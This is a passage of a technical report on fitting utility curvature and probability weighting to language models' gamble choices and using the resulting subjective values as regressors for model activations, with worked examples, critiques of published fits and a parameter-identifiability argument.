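# Using utility curvature and probability weighting fitted to an agent's choices as regressors for its activations

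## From an agent's choices to a test of its activations

In choice under risk, an agent chooses between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. Economists and psychologists often describe these choices with two curves. A utility function maps the size of a payoff to its worth to the agent, and a probability weighting function maps each probability to the weight the agent gives it. Both curves have a few free parameters, which researchers estimate from the agent's choices. They can then compute what any gamble is worth to that agent and look for this value in the firing of neurons, in brain-imaging signals or, in recent work, in the activations of an artificial neural network.

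The utility curvature and probability weighting fitted to an agent's choices give a number for each gamble, and a regression tests whether the network's activations vary with that number. But the number usually varies with the gamble's expected value, a much simpler quantity.

### What a gamble is worth to an agent

A gamble is a set of payoffs with stated probabilities. The simplest kind pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. A gamble's expected value (EV) is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its stated probability, so a 50% chance of $100 has an EV of $50.

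People usually don't value gambles at their EV. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and series of sure amounts. They used these choices to find each student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student valued as much as the gamble. The median for a 50% chance of $100 was $36, well below the EV of $50, which economists call risk aversion. The median for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times the EV of $5. A single taste for or against risk does not produce both results, which is one reason to use two curves.

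The most common utility function is a power of the payoff, u(x) = x^α, where the exponent α is the utility curvature. When α is below 1, each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median α of 0.88, at which the first $50 adds 31.3 units of utility and the next $50 adds 26.3. When α is 1, utility equals the payoff, and when α is above 1, large payoffs become disproportionately attractive.

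Probability weighting replaces p with a function w(p). Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived from axioms about preferences the form

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

Prelec calls these parameters α and β, but this report uses γ and δ because α is the exponent of utility. γ sets how strongly the curve bends. When γ and δ are both 1, the curve is the straight line w(p) = p. As γ falls towards 0, the curve comes closer to a step, which overweights small probabilities, underweights large ones, and gives similar weights to those in the middle. Raising δ lowers the whole curve between 0 and 1. The one-parameter version sets δ = 1, and its curve crosses the straight line at p = 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of γ. Prelec plotted this version with γ = 0.65 against the weighting functions that other researchers had estimated from choices, and found them all very close.

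The subjective utility (SU) of a gamble is its value computed with the agent's own fitted u and w. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, SU is w(p) times x^α. For a gamble with several possible gains, Tversky and Kahneman weight the utility of each gain by w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more), then add up the weighted utilities.

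Take the 50% chance of $100 again, for an agent with α = 0.88 and one-parameter γ = 0.65. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and 0.693^0.65 = 0.788, so:

w(0.5) = exp(−0.788) ≈ 0.455

u(100) = 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5

SU = 0.455 × 57.5 ≈ 26.2

The 26.2 is in units of utility, so it is meaningful only in comparison with other SU values for the same agent. The sure amount with a utility of 26.2 is 26.2^(1/0.88), or about $41. This is the agent's certainty equivalent, so the agent should choose a sure $42 over the gamble, and the gamble over a sure $40.

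Forty-one dollars is a little more than the $36 the students gave. Much of the gap arises because the 0.88 was fitted with a different weighting formula. With that formula, from Tversky and Kahneman, and its median parameter of 0.61, w(0.5) drops to about 0.42 and the certainty equivalent to about $37. Two weighting curves that look much alike on a graph can therefore give certainty equivalents more than three dollars apart for the same gamble.

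Which gambles the agent sees matters at least as much as how many it sees. To the nearest ten cents, the certainty equivalent of the 50% gamble is $45.5 both with the curved utility and w(p) = p, and with the Prelec weighting and α = 1. Repeating this gamble therefore would not distinguish the two kinds of agent. A 5% chance of $100 would, because it is worth $3.3 with curved utility alone and $13 with weighting alone. With both, it is worth $9.8.

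Real choices are noisy, so the model needs one more parameter. Choice sensitivity (φ) is the factor that turns a difference in SU into log-odds of choosing one gamble over the other:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(SU_A − SU_B))).

Suppose the agent described above chooses between $45 for certain, which has an SU of 28.5, and the gamble, which has an SU of 26.2. If φ = 0.5, it takes the gamble about 24% of the time. A larger φ brings that percentage closer to zero.

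### Activations, and two directions of regression

An activation is the number that one unit of a neural network outputs for a particular input. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its stacked layers produces a list of activations at every token. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies games rather than gambles, records activations in a typical way. It takes them from the residual stream, the state that each layer passes to the next, at the token just before the model writes the letter of its chosen option. The counterpart of an activation is a neuron's firing rate in an animal, or the blood-oxygen signal from a small volume of brain in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).

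An encoding model is a regression that predicts activations from properties of the gamble. For a single unit and gambles numbered i, the simplest version is

activation_i = b₀ + b₁ · SU_i + noise_i,

and the test is whether b₁ differs from zero. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, use essentially this equation for a brain signal and a fitted value. A probe is a regression in the other direction, which predicts a property of the gamble from activations, usually from many units at once. The network itself stays as it was. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026), for example, linear probes learn to predict the long-run value of a candidate next token from a language model's internal states, while the model's own parameters stay frozen.

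An encoding model can include both SU and EV as regressors, so it can estimate how much each explains of a unit's activity when the other is accounted for. A probe trained to predict SU doesn't make this comparison. Because it combines thousands of activations, it may predict SU well from units that follow payoff and probability separately, or from units that follow EV. Checking for this requires training a second probe or changing the target.

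### The two stages

The analysis proper goes as follows.

1. Estimate the parameters from choices. Show the agent many pairs of gambles, record which one it takes each time, and find the values of α, γ, φ and, in the two-parameter version, δ that make those choices most probable. Then compute SU for each gamble in the activation data. The resulting list of SU values, one per gamble, is the fitted regressor.
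2. Relate SU to activations. Record the agent's activations while it processes the gambles, and either regress them on the fitted regressor in an encoding model or train a probe to predict the fitted regressor from them. In both cases, compare the result with what EV achieves.

Studies carry out these steps differently. *Neural tracking of subjective value under risk and ambiguity in adolescence* estimates each participant's attitude to risk from a behavioural task and uses it to compute subjective values for the trials of a separate fMRI task. *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk* also computes values for each person, but it enters the weighted probability w(p) into the brain regression without multiplying it by a utility. Single-neuron studies in monkeys take a similar approach. For example, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism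 for binding values to space* (2022) fits each session's choices separately.

For language models, examples of the first stage are easier to find than examples of the second. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a curvature and a weighting parameter to models' choices between risky prospects. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles, built a smooth map of preference from the gambles the model kept, and regressed that map on the model's residual-stream activations, so their second stage is a probe. But the map has no α or γ, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model departs from EV because of payoffs or because of probabilities.

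Adding SU to a regression on EV lets a researcher test whether activations follow the value implied by this agent's choices, over and above EV. EV depends only on the gamble's payoffs and probabilities, so it is the same for every agent. A network might well represent EV because it has multiplied payoffs by probabilities, whether or not the result affects its choices. SU depends on the agent as well. For example, a 50% chance of $16 has an EV of $8 and a 5% chance of $100 has an EV of $5, but for the agent of the worked example their SU values are 5.2 and 7.5, so the order is reversed. If a unit responds more to the first gamble, its response is consistent with EV; if it responds more to the second, its response is consistent with the agent's own valuation. A regression on EV alone treats the second kind of response as noise.

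Gambles like this pair provide most of the evidence on that question. When SU and EV put the gambles in the same order with similar spacing, both regressors fit about equally well, so the question remains unanswered.

### Where the method comes from

The two-stage design comes from human neuroscience, where it is called model-based fMRI. *Model-based fMRI and its application to reward learning and decision making*, by O'Doherty, Hampton and Kim, describes it as correlating signals derived from a computational model with fMRI data from people doing a relevant task, to find brain regions whose responses fit the model. Conventional imaging shows that a region is active during a task. Researchers hoped that model-based fMRI would also show how the region carries out a particular process.

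Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, describe the usual sequence. Researchers specify a model of the thinking behind a subject's behaviour, fit its free parameters to that behaviour, generate the model's latent variables trial by trial, and regress the brain data on them. A latent variable is a quantity the model computes on the way to a choice, which nobody observes directly. In most of the early work, which concerned learning from rewards, the latent variable was typically the reward prediction error (the reward received minus the reward expected), and the fitted parameter was a learning rate, which governs how far each error moves the next expectation. Steinkamp, Chaker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data*, say that the approach is more than two decades old and that fitting behaviour first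 is a common strategy in the field.

For gambles, α and γ replace the learning rate, and SU replaces the learned value. A learned value depends on the history of rewards, which the experimenter can vary while keeping the picture on the screen the same. But for a given agent, the SU of a described gamble depends only on the payoffs and probabilities in the description, as does its EV. Separating a fitted quantity from its simpler alternative is therefore likely to be harder for gambles than it was for learning.

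The method has four difficulties, each of which can spoil a result by itself. First, choices may constrain the parameters only weakly, and very consistent choices can be among the least informative. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) leaves some fitted parameters uninterpreted wherever the choice model predicts 98% or more of a language model's choices. Second, the same trials may supply both the choices and the neural signal, so a chance fluctuation common to both can be mistaken for encoding. This overlap is partly present in *Common Sense in Choice*, which fits its parameters to choices made inside and outside the scanner. Third, SU and EV may be too strongly correlated for a regression to separate their effects. *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging* (Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues, 2013) describes such multicollinearity as a standing problem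 of model-based imaging. Fourth, errors in the estimated parameters carry over into the fitted regressor, which the second stage treats as exact. This may do little harm in some designs, since Wilson and Niv found that even gross errors in a learning rate hardly changed their fMRI results, but their finding may not hold for utility curvature.

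## Fitting utility curvature and probability weighting to a model's choices

The first stage estimates the parameters from a list of choices. Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions at little cost, so the number of choices seldom limits the estimates. The quality of the estimates depends more on which gambles the questions contain and how the questions present them.

### Collecting the choices

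Each question describes two gambles, labels them A and B, and asks for one letter. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated 20,000 such questions at random. The two gambles had equal expected values in half of the questions and different ones in the other half. Every gamble had two payoffs, and the chance of the larger one lay between 20% and 80%. Choices in this range help estimate utility curvature, but the range excludes small probabilities, where weighting changes a gamble's value by the largest proportion.

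The choice task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by Marks and Vollberg, is even narrower. Every gamble has a probability of 50%, so the choices can't show how weighting changes with probability. The payoffs are better planned, because pairs close to indifference provide most of the information in a fit. Almost any agent prefers a sure $50 to a 50% chance of $10, for example, so that choice provides almost no information about α. When the alternative was a sure gain or a sure loss, half of the sure amounts were within 20% of the gamble's EV, and only a fifth were more than 50% away.

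Each pair of gambles should also appear in both orders. If the riskier gamble always came first, a habit of answering "A" would look like risk-seeking. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested 20 language models and found that option order strongly affected conversational models but hardly affected models trained for mathematical reasoning.

### Sampled letters or log-odds

The simplest way to record a choice is to have the language model write its answer and note the letter, usually several times per question. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* took ten samples per question at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and found that taking 50 changed little. Sampling works with any language model, including those that reason at length before they answer. But ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model chooses an option. If the true rate of choosing "A" is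 50%, the observed share has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and if all ten answers are "A", the true rate could be 80% or 99.99%.

Alternatively, the researcher can calculate the log-odds of answering A rather than B, ln P("A") − ln P("B"), from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token. This takes one pass through the network and has no sampling noise. It also distinguishes preferences that would look the same in samples, since a 99% probability of answering A corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and a 99.99% probability to 9.2.

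This method requires access to the token probabilities, and the language model has to answer immediately with a single letter. If most of the probability goes to other tokens, such as the opening of an explanation, the ratio between the two letters may predict the eventual choice poorly. With a reasoning model, the log-odds at the end of one chain of reasoning show only how strongly that chain favored one option, so the researcher still has to sample many chains.

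Sampling settings also change φ. For single-letter answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so φ is 1.43 times as large at the 0.7 that Wang, Li and Chen used as at temperature 1. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If "A" and "B" hold all the probability between them, a letter with more than about 82% at temperature 1 has more than 90% at 0.7. The language model then always gives that letter, which makes a fairly mild preference look absolute.

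### The choice rule and its likelihood

The logistic rule of the previous section needs one addition, a term b for position bias:

P(choose first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[φ(SU_first − SU_second) + b])).

Here b is the log-odds of taking the first option when both are worth the same. With b = 0, the earlier agent with α = 0.88, γ = 0.65 and φ = 0.5 takes a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $45 about 24% of the time. With b = 1, it takes the gamble 46% of the time when the gamble comes first and 10% when it comes second. The average is 28% rather than 24%, so showing each order equally often doesn't remove the whole effect. A fit without b would put φ at about 0.40 on this pair, making the agent look less sensitive than it is.

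Suppose the language model sees pair i, in a given order, n_i times and takes the first option k_i times. If the rule predicts a probability P_i, the log-likelihood is

ln L(α, γ, δ, φ, b) = Σ_i [k_i ln P_i + (n_i − k_i) ln(1 − P_i)],

and the estimates are the parameter values that make this sum largest. A search can stop at a local peak. Marks and Vollberg therefore started each fit from several random points and kept the best result, while Wang, Li and Chen sampled from a Bayesian posterior instead. With log-odds data there are no counts, and the researcher can fit φ(SU_first − SU_second) + b to the measured log-odds by least squares.

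*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead finds the sure amount at which a language model is indifferent between that amount and each gamble, then fits the curves to those amounts by least squares. This method is simple, but it discards how sharply choices change around the point of indifference, which is needed to estimate φ.

A language model may also give an occasional answer that has nothing to do with the gambles. If the rule predicts an answer with a probability of 0.01% and the language model gives it anyway, the log-likelihood falls by 9.2, about as much as for 13 coin-flip guesses. The fit can avoid this penalty by lowering φ for all the choices. A lapse rate ε, the share of answers given at random, makes that unnecessary:

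P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε/2.

With ε = 0.02, the same answer lowers the log-likelihood by only 4.6. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule with such uniform lapses to estimate preferences jointly from fifteen choice tests.

Some fits leave φ out. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in utility directly as the log-odds, which amounts to setting φ = 1. The exponent α then has to account for noise as well as attitude to risk. For example, a risk-neutral but noisy agent with φ = 0.1 would choose a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $60 about 73% of the time, because the EVs differ by $10. With φ fixed at 1 and no probability weighting, α would have to be about 0.21 to give the same percentage, and the agent would seem extremely risk-averse. The paper's estimates of α for seven language models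 all lie between 0.42 and 0.60, and some of that apparent risk aversion may be noise.

### Choosing the shape of the curves

The main alternative to power utility is exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten under power utility but not under exponential utility. With w(p) = p, a power function with α = 0.88 and an exponential function with a = 0.0036 both value a 50% chance of $100 at about $45.5. For a 50% chance of $1,000, the power function gives $455 and the exponential function $185. The gambles therefore need a wide range of payoffs to distinguish the two functions, and a factor of ten or more is enough.

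The usual question about probability weighting is whether to fit δ or fix it at 1. The one-parameter Prelec curve always crosses the straight line at 0.37, so the second parameter is needed to fit an agent that underweights nearly all probabilities. At γ = 0.65, raising δ from 1 to 1.2 lowers w(0.5) from 0.45 to 0.39 and w(0.05) from 0.13 to 0.09. However, changing δ can affect predicted choices in partly the same way as changing α, which makes the two harder to estimate separately.

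Held-out likelihood is a good way to choose between functional forms. The researcher fits each form to some of the gamble pairs and computes the log-likelihood of the choices on the remaining pairs. Both orders of a pair, and all its repeats, should stay on the same side of the split so that the test set contains no questions used in the fit. An additional parameter is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction of new choices. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared accounts of human probability distortion partly in this way in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. An account in which people encode probabilities with noise and then infer them outperformed deterministic weighting functions. Prelec's formula is thus a convenient description, and a different shape may predict better.

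Wang, Li and Chen made the broadest comparison of utility functions for language models. They fitted ten classes of function to the choices of six language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy, the percentage of held-out choices that the fitted function predicted correctly.

| Language model | Best accuracy, different EVs | Best accuracy, equal EVs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% (Epstein–Zin) | 83.0% (Epstein–Zin) |
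| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% (CRRA) | 68.6% (CRRA) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% (CRRA) | 68.6% (CRRA) |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% (Epstein–Zin) | 72.4% (exponential) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% (Epstein–Zin) | 63.9% (Epstein–Zin) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% (expo-power) | 55.6% (expo-power) |

They conclude that utility functions describe the two instruction-tuned models reasonably well, and the base and reasoning models poorly. They also warn that earlier work often interpreted fitted parameters without checking the fit. That warning is sound, but the ranking of the models is less certain, for two reasons. On the pairs with different expected values, six of the seven accuracies reported for Qwen2.5-7B are identical to those for its instruction-tuned version, which suggests a copying error. The DeepSeek model, which normally reasons at length, could write at most 50 tokens.

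A deeper problem with the comparison between classes is that two equivalent functions scored differently. CRRA, short for constant relative risk aversion, is the function (x^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r). For r below 1, it is power utility with α = 1 − r, shifted and rescaled, so the two rank every pair of lotteries the same way. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a fitted r of 0.56, CRRA reached 82.7% and power utility 71.0%. This gap must come from the fitting procedure or from a mistake in the numbers.

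Something similar probably explains the 93.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Epstein–Zin utility is a formula from finance for payoffs over time, but with the fitted parameters it reduces almost exactly to the certainty equivalent of a CRRA agent with r = 3.5. CRRA reached only 55.8%. At r = 3.5, the CRRA utility of $500 exceeds that of $400 by about 0.00000005, so φ would have to be in the tens of millions to produce consistent choices, but the Bayesian prior gave more weight to values of a few units. Epstein–Zin values are in dollars, so they avoid this problem. Researchers can make such comparisons fairer by converting every SU to a certainty equivalent before applying φ.

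### When choices are almost deterministic

An agent that always answers the same question the same way is hard to fit. Suppose it always takes a sure $42 over a 50% chance of $100, and always takes the gamble over a sure $40. With w(p) = p, any α between 0.76 and 0.80 puts the gamble's value between those two amounts. At α = 0.78, the predicted probability of taking the sure $42 is 57% if φ = 1, 95% if φ = 10, and almost 100% if φ = 100. The likelihood keeps rising with φ and has no maximum. Once φ is very large, every α well inside that range fits equally well, and repeating the same questions doesn't narrow the range.

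Software still returns a number, often the largest φ it allows. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* capped sensitivity at 1,000 and treated that value as the sign of a deterministic agent. The other parameters can be more misleading because they may look ordinary. In a stock-trading task, Marks and Vollberg found three combinations of language model and prompt that gave identical answers to 1,350 questions. Their fits put loss aversion (the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain) at 1.106, with a 95% interval of 1.101 to 1.115. But the only evidence for loss aversion was that the language models never took a gamble whose possible gain equalled its possible loss, and any value slightly above 1 reproduces that. The interval is narrow because resampling deterministic choices produces nearly the same estimate each time.

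Spacing the sure amounts more finely around the point of indifference narrows the range for α. The log-odds of the answer tokens can help more, because they usually stay finite and graded even when the sampled letter never changes. A prior on φ also keeps the estimate finite, but it adds no information about the agent, so the resulting α may reflect the prior.

### Comparing the fit with expected value

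A fitted choice model is useful for the second stage only if it predicts choices better than EV does. For a fair comparison, EV should be fitted with its own φ and b, with α, γ and δ set to 1, and both models should be tested on the same held-out pairs. If the curves don't improve prediction, the analysis should stop there, because the differences between SU and EV are then as likely to be estimation error as preference.

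Many published checks are weaker than this. Wang, Lin and colleagues accept a fit if its predicted choice rates are off by no more than 0.20 on average and if McFadden's R², which here measures improvement in log-likelihood over random choice, is at least 0.10. Two of their seven language models fail, but an agent that simply follows EV would pass easily. A fit can also pass with implausible parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passes with a loss aversion of 0.010, which looks like the lower limit of the search. Wang, Li and Chen include linear utility among their classes but report no accuracy for it, so their percentages for pairs with different EVs don't show how much the curves add to accuracy. On pairs with equal EVs, EV can't predict the choice, so accuracy above 50% is evidence of some other regularity.

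Marks and Vollberg compare the fits with and without curvature, but on the same choices they used for fitting. For the language model kimi-k2.5, adding curvature to expected value raised the log-likelihood of about 2,700 choices by 355. For gpt-5-nano, the increase was only 0.5. The fit for gpt-5-nano improved clearly only with loss aversion and separate exponents for gains and losses.

Accuracy gives a different impression of gpt-5-nano, rising from 81.7% with EV to 88.4% with curvature. This is because about a fifth of the pairs had equal EVs. EV predicts exactly 50% for those pairs, which the analysis counts as predicting the gamble, but gpt-5-nano usually took the sure option. A tiny curvature breaks some of these ties and so raises accuracy, even though the predicted probabilities stay close to 50%. This is a good reason to judge the fits by likelihood.

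The hurdle will be highest for reasoning models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the choice rates of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected value, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models.

### How the question changes the parameters

So far the procedure has assumed that each language model has one pair of curves to find. The evidence for this is poor. Marks and Vollberg asked language models to rate how winning or losing various amounts would feel, from −50 to +50, and fitted a power function to the ratings. Two of them, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, gave ratings under three conditions: each outcome in a separate prompt, each with the earlier ratings in view, and all outcomes together in one prompt. Each condition had 30 simulated participants, which were independent runs with different random selections of questions. The fitted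 exponents for gains were:

| Task and language model | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | All in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, gpt-5-nano | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Gambling, kimi-k2.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Stock trading, gpt-5-nano | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Stock trading, kimi-k2.5 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

With an exponent of 0.16, a £10 gain is rated only 1.4 times as high as a £1 gain, compared with 9.5 times as high with an exponent of 0.98. The bounded scale may exaggerate the curvature in separate prompts, and asking for a list of ratings may encourage an even spread. However, the middle condition still asked for one rating at a time, and it closed about a fifth to a half of the gap between the other two. When gpt-5-nano chose between sure amounts and gambles that mixed a gain with a loss, its exponent for gains was 0.51, which matches none of the three exponents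 from its gambling ratings.

Context changed choices as well as ratings. When a gamble had a higher EV than the sure option, Kimi-k2.5 took it 94% of the time in separate prompts, 74% with its earlier answers in context, and 82% when all the choices came in one prompt. For gambles with a lower EV, the figures were 10%, 26% and 2%.

An agent can choose one gamble yet put a higher price on the other. A preregistered experiment used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It included 28 pairs that set a likely small payoff against an unlikely large one, and eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. In separate calls, the experimenter asked the language model which gamble it preferred and what selling price it would put on each. The experimenter asked every question ten times in each of three formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning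 settings.

If c is the share of choices for the safer gamble and v the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price, two independent answers conflict at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, this rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. In most conflicts, the language models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, which happened at rates of 38.9% at the lowest setting and 25.4% at the highest. Noise alone would produce some conflict, but the lowest conflict rates compatible with the observed shares, however the answers are paired, were still 34.2% and 27.1%. The conflict rate was low in the eight pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so a general inability to compare gambles is unlikely to explain the conflict.

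No values of α and γ can reproduce this pattern, because a gamble with a higher SU also has a higher certainty equivalent. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 both have an EV of $8. If w(p) = p, an agent must have an α below 1 to choose the safer gamble, but above 1 to price the riskier one higher. A researcher would therefore call the same language model risk-averse after fitting only its choices and risk-seeking after fitting only its prices.

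People show the same reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the comparison of choices with valuations back to experiments by Lichtenstein, and describes later studies that test whether people choose differently when a choice appears alone or as one row of a list. In language models, the effect extends beyond gambles. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in judgments about items and prices, which depended on the form of the question and on the model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, replacing stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs moved the choices of leading conversational models sharply away from EV, and those of reasoning models more moderately. Wang, Li and Chen found that instructions also changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a 13-question test of risk tolerance, from 23 with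 neutral instructions to 16 when it was told to be cautious and 45 when it was told to be aggressive.

One response is to pool the tests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* combines its tests in one shared utility function because no single test identifies all the function's parameters. Pooling makes sense when the tests differ mainly in what they can measure, but when they produce opposite preferences, a pooled α may not describe any of them.

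It is safer to collect the choices with the same wording, context and reasoning setting as the recordings. This can be awkward because the choices need two options, while the recordings often use one gamble at a time. A similar contrast moved Marks and Vollberg's exponents for gains from 0.30 or less to nearly 1. Researchers can at least measure the mismatch by asking for a price in the recording prompt and checking whether parameters fitted to choices predict that price better than EV does. If they don't, a failure to find SU in the activations might only mean that the language model valued the gambles differently during the recordings.

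## Checking what the fit can recover

A search for the most probable parameters returns estimates even when the choices don't determine them. To test for this with parameter recovery, the researcher simulates choices from an agent with known parameters, refits the model and compares the estimates with the true values. Regressor recovery compares the SU values computed from those estimates with the SU values computed from the true parameters. It matters more for the second stage, because the regression on activations uses SU and doesn't use α, γ or δ directly.

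### Simulating and refitting

The procedure has six steps.

1. Copy the experiment. Use the same pairs of gambles, in the same orders and with the same number of repeats, as in the real choices.
2. Choose the true parameters. Four values of α and three each of γ, δ and φ make a grid of 108 simulated agents. Add an agent that follows EV, with α = γ = δ = 1.
3. Simulate. For each agent, compute the choice probability for every question and draw an answer at random. Repeat this a few hundred times to get many sets of choices.
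4. Refit every set with the same software, parameter limits and starting points as the real fit.
5. Compare the estimates with the truth. For each agent, report the bias (the average estimate minus the true value), the spread of the estimates, and the correlations between the estimates of different parameters.
6. Compute SU for every gamble in the activation data, once with the true parameters and once with the estimates, and correlate the two lists. Then remove the best linear prediction from EV from both lists and correlate what remains.

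If the real data are log-odds, step 3 adds random error to the predicted log-odds instead of drawing letters. This error is about as large as the residuals of the real fit.

The grid is necessary because some parameter values are easier to recover than others, as *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* reports for prospect theory. Recovery can therefore fail in one region of the grid even when the average is good. To show where recovery fails, *Parameter Recovery Analysis*, a worked example for a related choice model, plots the errors against the agent's true choice sensitivity, because a very noisy agent's choices contain little information about its utilities. The example also shows that a small simulation gives only a rough estimate of how often the intervals contain the true value. With 50 simulated data sets, correctly calibrated 90% intervals might contain it anywhere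 from 82% to 98% of the time.

Bias alone is a poor summary because positive and negative errors cancel, so Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, also reported the average absolute error. Their simulated agents had an α of 0.8 or 1.2 and made 60 choices, about 80% of which agreed with the agent's utilities. They started each search at the true parameters, which is a sensible way to measure the information in the choices. A researcher who wants to check the whole analysis should instead use the starting points that the fit to real data will use, because the true parameters won't be known then.

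Recovery also assumes that the choice model is correct, since the same model generates and fits the data. Real choices can partially check that assumption. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) estimated the same person's parameters from different sets of choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and found generally low correlations between the estimates. A researcher can do the same with a language model by fitting its choices on two different sets of gambles and comparing the two lists of SU.

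### Why the regressor needs its own check

How much an error in a parameter estimate harms the regressor depends on the parameter and the design. An error in φ does no direct harm, because φ doesn't enter SU. If every gamble in the activation data offers a single payoff with a probability of 50%, an error in γ multiplies every SU by the same constant, which a regression absorbs into its coefficient. In other designs, a modest error in one parameter can ruin the part of the regressor that matters.

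The EV-orthogonal remainder is what is left of SU after removing its best linear prediction from EV. When a regression includes both SU and EV, the coefficient on SU depends only on how activations vary with this remainder. The correlation between true and estimated SU is a poor measure of how well the fit recovers the remainder, because EV may account for most of the variation in both.

Take nine gambles that pay $20, $50 or $100 with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and two possible errors of estimation:

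| True parameters | Estimated parameters | Correlation of SU | Correlation of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6, δ = 0.9, γ = 0.65 | α = 0.8, δ = 1.2, γ = 0.65 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| α = 0.9, δ = 1, γ = 1 | α = 1.1, δ = 1, γ = 1 | 0.996 | −1.00 |

The regressor is equally good in both rows by the usual correlation. But in the second row the remainder has the wrong sign, so a unit whose activation rose with the agent's true valuation would appear to fall with it once EV was in the regression.

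A short calculation explains the reversal. With w(p) = p and α close to 1,

SU = p·x^α ≈ px + (α − 1)·px·ln x.

The first term is EV, so the remainder comes from the second term, whose factor is −0.1 when α = 0.9 and +0.1 when α = 1.1. The remainder measures only the agent's departure from EV. An error of 0.2 in α is small compared with α but twice as large as that departure.

For the simulated agent that follows EV, the true remainder is always zero, so a correlation can't be computed. The researcher should instead report the standard deviation of the estimated remainder, which comes entirely from estimation error. If the remainder from the real fit has a standard deviation no larger than this, the fit provides no good evidence that the agent's values differ from EV.

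### An exact trade-off between α and δ

Many experiments use gambles with a single non-zero payoff. For these gambles, the two-parameter Prelec function has a defect that no number of noiseless choices can remove. SU is the product of w(p) and x^α, which can be written as one exponential:

SU = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ) · x^α = exp(α ln x − δ(−ln p)^γ).

Now multiply α and δ by the same positive number c. The whole exponent is multiplied by c, so

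SU_new = exp(c[α ln x − δ(−ln p)^γ]) = SU^c.

Raising positive numbers to a positive power preserves their order, so all such gambles keep the same ranking under the new parameters. An agent that always takes the option with the higher SU therefore makes the same choices under either set of parameters. Its choices can determine at most γ and the ratio of α to δ.

An agent with (α, δ) = (0.6, 0.9) thus ranks these gambles the same way as an agent with (0.8, 1.2), if both have the same γ. With γ = 1, an agent with (0.8, 0.8) has SU = (px)^0.8, which is EV raised to the power 0.8. It therefore ranks every single-payoff gamble exactly as EV does, even though its α alone would suggest risk aversion and its weighting function lies above the straight line.

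Sure amounts don't help, because a sure amount is a gamble with p = 1. The certainty equivalent of a single-payoff gamble is

SU^(1/α) = x · exp(−(δ/α)(−ln p)^γ),

which contains only the ratio δ/α. Both the (0.6, 0.9) and the (0.8, 1.2) agent, with γ = 0.65, value a 50% chance of $100 at $30.7, so asking for prices instead of choices leaves the problem as it was.

The exact result depends on Prelec's formula, but other formulas can come close to it. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* fits people's choices between lotteries with one gain each, using power utility and

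w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

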